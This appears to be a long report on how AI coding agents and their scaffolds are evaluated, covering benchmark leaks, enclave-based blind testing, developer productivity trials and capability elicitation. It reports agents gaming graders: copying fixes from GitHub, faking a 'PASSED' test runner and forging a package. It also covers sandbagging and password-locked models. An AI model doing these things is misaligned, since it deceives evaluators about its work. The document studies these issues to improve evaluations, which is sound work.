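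With one exception, the engineers repaired the instructions or the grading software and left the hidden tests unchanged. When engineers corrected an instruction after an audit, a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its fix, had to solve the task from the new text. Checking the 200 tasks flagged in the final audit took 23 engineers 404 hours, or about two hours a task.

To make answers harder to find, the team also removed the later project history and cut off the network while the agent works, except for its connection to the model. They did this because a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of them once GitHub was blocked. Losing those 114 tasks lowered its score by 15.6 percentage points on 731 tasks.

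Some of those 114 may have been bad luck on a rerun. A separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, counted changes in both directions after blocking the leaks. For one model, 186 passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes, a much less even split than chance would have produced.

The last major change is that V2 copies the agent's code changes to a fresh machine and tests them there. The old software ran the tests on the virtual machine the agent had just used, so an agent could replace the program that runs Python with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks. Testing on a fresh machine caught models that had forged a software package when they couldn't download the real one. However, the comparison of three scaffolds in the same paper, described earlier, lacked this protection because it graded each attempt on the machine the agent had used.

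V2 has two limits as a test of scaffolds. First, its tasks are older than the models, so a model may remember a fix even when the network is locked. Second, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code fails only 4 of the 642 tasks, so a better scaffold could raise its score by less than 1 point.

### Remedies and their costs

Blocking network access takes little effort and stops most lookups, but it breaks some tasks. Liu and Han dropped eight tasks whose graders needed a public website, and supplied software packages from a local copy. An offline test also can't measure an add-on meant to improve web research. SWE-Bench Pro Verified blocks only a list of code-hosting sites, so the rest of the web stays available, including any code-hosting site its creators forgot to list.

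Tasks newer than the model rule out memorised answers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. The recent problems might have been harder, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Testers have to keep collecting and checking new tasks as earlier ones age, so scores from different months come from different tests. They also still need to block network access, because the solution to a new problem may already be online.

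Altering tasks is another way to keep models from relying on memorized answers. The trade-data benchmark uses a random number to generate new records, and its software produces the right answer for each version, so repeating the test takes almost no extra work. But a model can still learn the template, much as the automatic searches described earlier exploited patterns in how a test was built. Tasks that software can generate also tend to be more artificial than real bugs.

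A private test set protects against both memorized and looked-up answers while it stays private. Testing a model through its provider's service sends the questions to that provider, which could store them. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could list the wrong answers in LoCoMo only because its answer key was public. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions secret while publishing what the test measures, how it is scored and the evidence that it works, as the makers of the American SAT exam do. That is sensible, but readers still have to trust whoever holds the questions, and some companies that run private benchmarks also sell services to the firms they rank.

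Competitions such as those on Kaggle give entrants feedback on their scores during development, but use a hidden test set to decide the final ranking. This suits scaffolds well because developers can tune as much as they like and still face new tasks at the end. However, a competition compares whole entries, so it won't show which component helped, and the team with the most time to tune may still win.

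Log inspection can catch lookups, planted answers and tricks that fool the grader. Terminal-Bench now requires logs for every successful attempt and has a model examine them, and submitters can appeal. Reviewers can wrongly flag or wrongly clear an attempt, and a memorised fix usually looks just like an original one. In a paired comparison, the measured difference comes entirely from the tasks where the two scaffolds got different results. If they disagree on 8% of 500 tasks, a person only has to read the logs for those 40 tasks to check it. This won't reveal differences that contamination hid, for example on a memorised task that both scaffolds passed.

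### Hiding the questions and the model

Testers who want to keep their questions secret would ideally run the model on their own computers, but developers rarely hand over a valuable model. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations, in which the developer can't see the questions and the tester can't see the model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

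The test runs in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company operating it can't read the contents. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One party rents the enclave. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and both parties check that this is the software they agreed on.
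2. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, each through an encrypted connection.
3. Each party reviews the other's code, with secret parts blacked out. Software checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which can't send data outside.
4. When both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

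In the pilot, the non-profit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased safety prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinates the process, ran an earlier trial in 2024 with the UK's institute and Anthropic, but that trial used a public model and public questions.

Encryption adds less than 5% to the computation. Legal agreements and code review were larger burdens. Gemini depends on some proprietary functions that Google's engineers could not easily replace, so AVERI had to accept code it couldn't fully inspect.

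The design also assumes that the cloud provider won't conspire with the chip maker. Here Google was the cloud provider, owned the model, and ran the service that verified the enclave's fingerprint. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires extra trust in Google. Even so, secretly copying the questions would be much harder than when a tester sends them to an ordinary online service.

The pilot tested a model's answers to prompts, not an agent's work. To compare two scaffolds this way, the parties would also have to fit the tools, project files and graders inside the enclave, and each scaffold's developer might also have code to keep secret. The expense might make sense for a government testing dangerous capabilities. A company choosing a coding add-on could more easily test it on bugs from its own private code, block network access, and sign a contract that forbids the model's provider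 from keeping the data.

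## Trials with people and evidence from products in use

Even a private benchmark with no leaks measures only what an agent does alone. A user also has to write the request, wait for the result, check it and fix what is wrong. Let T be the time a task takes by hand, a the time spent prompting and waiting, c the time spent checking, and p the chance that the agent's work is usable. If the user redoes failed work from scratch,

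expected time with the agent = a + c + (1 − p) × T

The agent saves time only if a + c is less than p × T, where a is the time spent prompting and waiting, c is the time spent checking, p is the agent's success rate, and T is the time the task takes without the agent. On a one-hour task with 15 minutes of prompting and waiting and 10 minutes of checking, the agent has to succeed more than 42% of the time. An add-on that raises p from 50% to 55% saves 3 minutes per task. If it also makes the user wait 4 minutes longer for the agent, the user loses a minute per task, even though the benchmark score has gone up by 5 points.

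### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

Early trials of AI coding tools often used simple tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a basic web server as quickly as possible, and GitHub's Copilot cut the time by 56%. The models' training data probably included many such servers, and few developers spend most of their working time writing them.

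In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested real work instead. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

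The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside economists had predicted a 39% saving, and outside machine-learning specialists had predicted 38%.

People were free to ignore the tool that slowed them down, but they most likely kept using it because they thought it was helping. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about AI's effect. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower method because it was easier.

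Screen recordings show that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that agents could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation or tests that the maintainers required. Such work could still pass a benchmark that runs only functional tests.

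The result applies to early-2025 tools and to experts working in large projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it, and thought that more reliable models or better scaffolds could speed up the same developers.

### The follow-up, and the tasks that developers held back

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which had started in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

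METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

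A trial can greatly understate the benefit of AI if developers hold back even a small share of their tasks. Suppose AI would halve the time spent on the fifth of tasks they hold back, and saves 4% on the rest. The trial would find a 4% saving, but the saving across all tasks would be about 13% if the tasks were equally long.

Other problems arose after randomisation. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

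*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a 20% speed-up, compared with 6% in the unadjusted data, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a high figure. METR thinks AI probably was speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its own data very weak evidence of how much.

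### What users believe about their own speed

In the first trial, what participants believed differed from what was measured by almost 40 points. METR (2026) has since surveyed 349 technical workers about tools in use around March 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked about the value of their work, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

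The time AI saves on tasks can differ from the gain in overall progress because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them quick. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, but the dashboard isn't necessarily worth a week of progress.

METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. They may have been better judges or may have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The sample was also far from random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

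These answers can't be compared directly with the trial results because the people and the tools differed. But if experienced developers can be wrong about whether AI as a whole saves them time, their impression that a new memory tool has made them 5% faster is very weak evidence.

### Semantic search, offline and in use

A company with many users can run an A/B test, randomly assigning some users to the new version of a scaffold and others to the old one. This avoids some of METR's difficulties, because nobody has to give up AI or report their own hours.

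In November 2025, Cursor published an offline test and an A/B test of semantic search, an add-on for coding agents. Coding agents often search a project with grep, which finds exact text. Semantic search compares embeddings, so it can find code by meaning. In an example from Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search*, a question about authentication leads to a file that never uses the word. The agent had both kinds of search in one condition and only traditional tools, such as grep, in the other. The table follows the account in ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025).

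| Measure | Difference with semantic search |
|---|---|
| Offline: accuracy on questions about code | 12.5% higher on average |
| In use: agent-written code that users kept | 0.3% higher |
| In use: the same, in projects with at least 1,000 files | 2.6% higher |
| In use: follow-up requests from dissatisfied users | 2.2% more common without it |

The offline figures are relative improvements, according to the chart reproduced by turbopuffer, which supplies Cursor's search database. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 67.5% would therefore count as 12.5%. Cursor did not give the starting accuracy. The gains ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 23.5% for Composer, Cursor's own model. Cursor had trained Composer with semantic search, so part of the 23.5% may arise because Composer does worse without a tool it was trained to use.

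Cursor says the effects in use are much smaller because many requests don't need a search. That is plausible, and it fits the larger effect in big projects. The measures also differ, since an agent can answer a question about the code wrongly and still write code that the user keeps. Both figures are valid, but a customer deciding whether the add-on matters should care more about the effects in use. The one-line summary on Cursor's research page gives the 12.5% figure but mentions better code retention without a number.

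ZenML points out that Cursor did not publish the A/B test's length, sample size or significance levels. These details matter a great deal for an effect as small as 0.3%. Detecting a rise from 80% to 80.3% in the share of code changes that users keep, with 80% power, would take about 280,000 independent changes in each group. Cursor may well have had that many, but readers can't tell.

GitHub later added a similar tool to its Copilot agent. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that tasks took 2% less time, with no change in quality.

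Cursor continues to test scaffold changes this way. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures of quality. One is the share of the agent's code still in the project after a set time. The other is user satisfaction, which a language model judges from the user's next message. Moving on to the next feature suggests the user is satisfied, while pasting in an error report suggests they aren't. Both measures are imperfect, since code can survive because nobody checked it, for instance. But they helped Cursor reject the idea of using a more expensive model to summarise long conversations, which had seemed promising but made a negligible difference to quality.

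### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product, with no change to the service that runs the models.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
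- On 26 March, it began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. It removed the line four days later.

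Anthropic's tests failed in a different way each time. They had shown that lower reasoning effort made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. The company misjudged which of these its users cared about, and no benchmark score could have measured that.

The reasoning bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone resumed after an hour's break, and ordinary benchmark tasks run without such a break. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Finding the cause took more than a week.

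The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only after it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The worst result from a broad set tends to exaggerate the damage, though seeing it with both models makes chance a less likely explanation. A one-line change was easy to undo, so Anthropic could act on this evidence without the proof that a claim of improvement would require.

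User reports were useful here, even though users are poor judges of their own speed, because they pointed to specific faults, such as forgetfulness and repetition, that engineers could look for. At first, however, Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It now plans to test every change to the system prompt on each model, have more staff use the public version, and release risky changes gradually. A gradual release can also serve as an experiment if the users who get the change first are chosen at random.

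### Guidance for trials with people

Two papers deal with the problems of running trials with people. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run studies of how AI affects human performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out 33 guidelines that borrow from medicine, psychology and other fields.

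**Changing versions.** One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests partway through their work, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at the same time, the comparison can remain fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If participants have different versions, the results are harder to interpret. Kelly and colleagues recommend keeping the model version the same throughout a trial. The scaffold needs to stay the same too, because a trial of Claude Code that ran from early March to late April would have tested several versions of the product.

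**Control participants who use AI anyway.** A patient can't easily obtain an experimental drug, but anyone can open a chatbot. If a share k of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the treatment group,

measured effect = (1 − k) × true effect

If k is 25%, a 20-point benefit would look like 15 points. Experts suggested blocking websites, lending participants restricted laptops, or letting them admit afterwards, without penalty, that they broke the rules. Some experts would then exclude those participants, which can bias the comparison just as leaving out crashed runs can.

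A novice may get little from a tool that would help them a great deal six months later. Researchers can train participants first, or randomise separately within groups of similar experience. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* notes that the only developer in METR's first trial with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was 38% faster with AI. One developer is weak evidence, however, and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

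**Outcomes that matter.** Kelly and colleagues warn against measures that AI can raise without improving the work. In METR's first trial, for example, developers wrote 47% more code for each hour a task was forecast to take when they could use AI, but the work took 19% longer. A study that measured lines of code per hour worked would have reported a gain of roughly 24%.

Kelly and colleagues also want a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. METR's original slowdown finding would not meet it, because its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 3%.

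Participants nearly always know whether they have access to AI, so their expectations can affect the result. This matters less when everyone has the same agent and only a hidden component differs, as in some A/B tests.

### What a trial can attribute to one component

METR's trials measured what happened when people could use AI. The results depend on the model, the scaffold, the developers' skill and their choices about when to use the tools, so they can't show what any one contributed. An A/B test can isolate one component's effect on users, but not its effect on the model. For example, if an agent gets better at finding code, people may start giving it harder jobs, and the share of satisfied users might not change. Measuring the effect on the model requires fixed tasks, as in the experiments described earlier.

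Trials like METR's are also too imprecise to measure the effect of most add-ons. If results varied as much per task as in the first trial, detecting a 5% change in completion time with 80% power would take about 5,000 tasks. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, the developers' pay alone would come to $1.5 million.

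## Finding the best a model can do: capability elicitation

Someone who buys an add-on wants to know how much it will help in ordinary use. But safety evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks, want to know whether any reasonable amount of effort could get a model to do such a thing. To find out, they improve the prompts, tools and scaffold to get the best performance they can, which is called capability elicitation.

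Missing an ability can do far more harm than reporting a false gain. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes half the tasks in a hacking test. The model scores 35% in a poor scaffold, although a better one would get it to 60%. The developer releases the model without the safeguards, and criminals may find the better scaffold. If instead a lucky run scores 55% when the model's true rate is 48%, the developer only adds the safeguards a little early. Incentives can also make missed abilities more likely in safety tests. A vendor of memory tools wants a high score, but a company facing a safety test may prefer a low one and has little reason to search hard for a better scaffold.

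The elicitation guidelines from METR (2024) give three reasons for not testing a model exactly as it comes. Someone might steal the model and retrain it. Users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools. The developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, which is harder to get away with when evaluators try to improve its performance.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training.

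### Lower bounds and lucky winners

If S(M, h) is again the average score of model M in scaffold h, the best the model can do is

C(M) = the largest S(M, h) over all sensible scaffolds h

No scaffold that the evaluators try can beat this, so S(M, h) ≤ C(M), and a measured score is a lower bound on the model's ability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that METR treats its published results as lower bounds. The bound holds only if the successes are genuine, because leaked answers or a lenient grader can push a score above what the model could achieve without them.

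Trying many scaffolds is the right way to raise a lower bound on C(M). But the highest of many noisy scores can exceed C(M) by chance, so evaluators need to confirm the best scaffold's score on held-out tasks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends splitting the tasks three ways in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators experiment by hand on two to five tasks, tune the prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. The guide calls tuning on the final tasks "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It mainly covers tests without agents, but the same split works for scaffolds.

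On a small benchmark, the split leaves few tasks for the final score. If evaluators hold back 25 of 100 tasks and the winning scaffold passes 60% of them, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so they can be 95% confident only that its true pass rate is above about 44%. The guide presents its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark doesn't need most of its tasks for tuning.

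Evaluators who only want to know whether a model can ever do a particular task can skip this step, because one verified success shows that it can.

### How METR sorts failures

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators practise on a development set and take the final score from a test set. They start with the best scaffold available and some basic fine-tuning, then read the failed runs and sort them into three kinds:

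- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or the agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, while one that checks less may miss errors.

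Evaluators try to fix spurious failures, real failures, and tradeoffs on the development set. On the test set, they must remove spurious failures but leave the real ones. They can also fix a tradeoff on the test set if they decided to do so earlier.

The guidelines deliberately favour higher scores. Evaluators may choose which runs to exclude or repeat, but not to lower the total. They may even count a run with a spurious failure, such as a refusal, as a success. This is too generous for a lower bound, since a model that refuses a hacking task might have failed it even if it had tried. Fixing the fault and rerunning the task, which the guidelines also allow, gives better evidence.

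METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that, for its main paper on time horizons, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. When tuning effort differs between models, a chart of their scores over time partly reflects that difference.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's default agents

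METR reports many of its results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Sceptics had asked whether METR was underestimating these horizons by not using the vendors' own coding products.

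In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before every step, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate them. Only the highest-rated action runs. Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate instructions than the two defaults, ReAct and Triframe, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

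METR estimated the uncertainty with bootstrap samples, which redraw the results at random, with repeats, to imitate new experiments. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference is significant. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, Claude Code and ReAct are almost exactly tied on Opus, and Triframe leads Codex by about one standard error.

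The test supports METR's conclusion that the vendors' scaffolds aren't obviously better than its own. It doesn't establish that they perform equally well, because the data could still be consistent with a useful advantage for Claude Code. The percentages alone don't show how wide the uncertainty is.

Several of METR's choices make that conclusion more convincing. METR looked for tasks on which the vendors' products did unusually badly and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. Correcting this could only help the vendors' products. METR gave each model the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus's score in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off by the limit, so METR ran it again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

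METR's main explanation is that people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex, while METR's tests run with no one present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR's tasks also probably differ from the ones users bring to these products.

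METR thinks that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could help moderately. GPT-5-Codex, another version of the model, might also do better in Codex. METR doubts that this would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large gain. Its earlier tests with other models found no major improvement, but all of these models date from 2025.

### When the set-up hid much of the ability

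In a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues, cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. An evaluator who used only low elicitation would have reported about half of what the model could do. But "high elicitation" can include better tools, more attempts and a way of choosing between answers, so the 29-point gap can't be credited to the scaffold's design alone.

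In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026* that this run used an adapter that carried the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The model scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold.

ARC Prize published more detailed results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In the standard scaffold, the model has to write visible notes about anything it will need later, while the adapter keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

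| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, with adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

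Runs with the adapter cost less at every setting, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the gain. The best scores without and with the adapter, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is still 35.9 points when both runs use the maximum. The comparison is a like-for-like test of what the adapter does for this model.

Comparing one model's adapted score with another model's standard score is unfair. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard scaffold, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Comparing that 81.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score of 100% would reverse the ranking. ARC Prize keeps provider-specific settings out of its standard scaffold to avoid such mismatches, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

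A safety evaluator should care more about the adapted score. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex already retain reasoning and use compaction, so ordinary users benefit from both. Under METR's definitions, losing the reasoning after every move would be a spurious failure.

This probably also explains why METR found so little difference. Its default agents seem to have provided what the models needed, while the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold did not provide something that OpenAI trains its models to use. The missing tools in the GAIA experiment may have had a similar effect.

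### How the budget limits the score

An evaluator can also miss an ability by stopping the agent too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with up to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual limits. The models could submit an answer, keep working and submit again. They learned whether each answer was correct in only one of the two conditions.

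The extra tokens helped a great deal on command-line tasks, advanced mathematics and difficult academic questions. They helped much less on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The advanced mathematics sample had only 12 problems, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

Telling a model when it is right is similar to the answer-key problem in the early studies of self-correction. Whether this feedback is fair when eliciting capabilities depends on the danger being tested. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but someone following a model's instructions for making a poison may have no safe way to check them.

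AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget can affect measured hacking ability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% time horizon on a set of narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

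Long tasks are the first to exhaust a token budget. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a person would need, roughly as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

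Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens made almost no difference in METR's test, but the test started from 8 million tokens and used other tasks. Evaluators have to check each combination of model, scaffold and task.

### Testing the search on a model with a known ability

When an evaluator doesn't find a dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or the search may have been too weak. One way to tell is to run the same search on a model whose ability is known.

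METR suggests testing an elicitation method on a password-locked model. Trainers teach the model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret password. Evaluators then try to recover the hidden ability without the password. Suppose the model scores 20% when locked and 60% when unlocked. A method that raises the locked score to 50% has recovered only 30 of the 40 hidden points, so evaluators would have good reason to distrust its results on other models.

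Passing this test would not prove that the search finds everything. An ability that trainers deliberately locked may be easier to recover than one that is hidden for other reasons or one that needs a tool nobody has built yet. METR did not make the test a strict requirement, but it does ask evaluators to try their whole procedure on a familiar reference model and check that the score looks reasonable.

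### When to stop searching

Evaluators can stop searching once they confirm a score above the danger threshold, but a score below it is harder to act on because the next scaffold might do better.

Under METR's rule, evaluators continue elicitation until no spurious failures remain on the development set and they have dealt with every major type of failure (or the five most important types, if new ones keep appearing). AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would let evaluators stop adding computation once the model stops reaching harder tasks.

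A plateau can be misleading. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a limit on turns or time can flatten the curve even when the model could make further progress. More tokens also wouldn't have restored the reasoning that the old ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discarded. Evaluators therefore need to vary both the scaffold and the budget, and read the failed runs to see what went wrong.

Probability can help evaluators decide whether to try another scaffold. If scaffolds come from one pool in random order, the chance that the next one will beat all n tried so far is 1/(n + 1), which is 10% after nine scaffolds and 5% after 19. This formula doesn't estimate how large the improvement would be, and it doesn't apply to a new idea from outside the pool.

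At the end, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. It accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works. It recommends having another team try to beat the score later, to test how far such declarations can be trusted.

Not every model needs this much effort. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that weak elicitation is acceptable as long as the developer is doing the full evaluation well by the time a model becomes dangerous. That seems sensible for a model far below the threshold, but the jump from 17.5% to 98.0% with low reasoning effort shows that it can be hard to judge from a single scaffold whether a model is far below it.

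### Reporting the effort and the failures

Readers can't interpret a low score unless they know how hard the evaluators tried. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record every change they made, including settings they later discarded, along with the reason for each change and its effect on the results. AISI has its researchers share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

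The report should also state the budget. In a note, METR (2026) argues that a raw score is enough when extra spending barely changes it. If the score is still rising with spending, the measure has to account for it. The simplest way is to publish the whole curve of scores against tokens or dollars.

Evaluators might usefully report that they spent three weeks on 14 scaffolds, chose one using 300 tasks, and found that the model with that scaffold passed 41% of 100 held-out tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 51%. They would also report that each attempt was limited to 10 million tokens and that the score was still rising at that limit. Readers would then know that the model could probably score well above 41% with more tokens.

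Some companies will want to keep their best scaffold secret, either because competitors could copy it or because it could help criminals. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that they also publish a score from a known public scaffold and show that their own does at least as well. If the secret scaffold does worse, the company hasn't searched hard enough for a good one.
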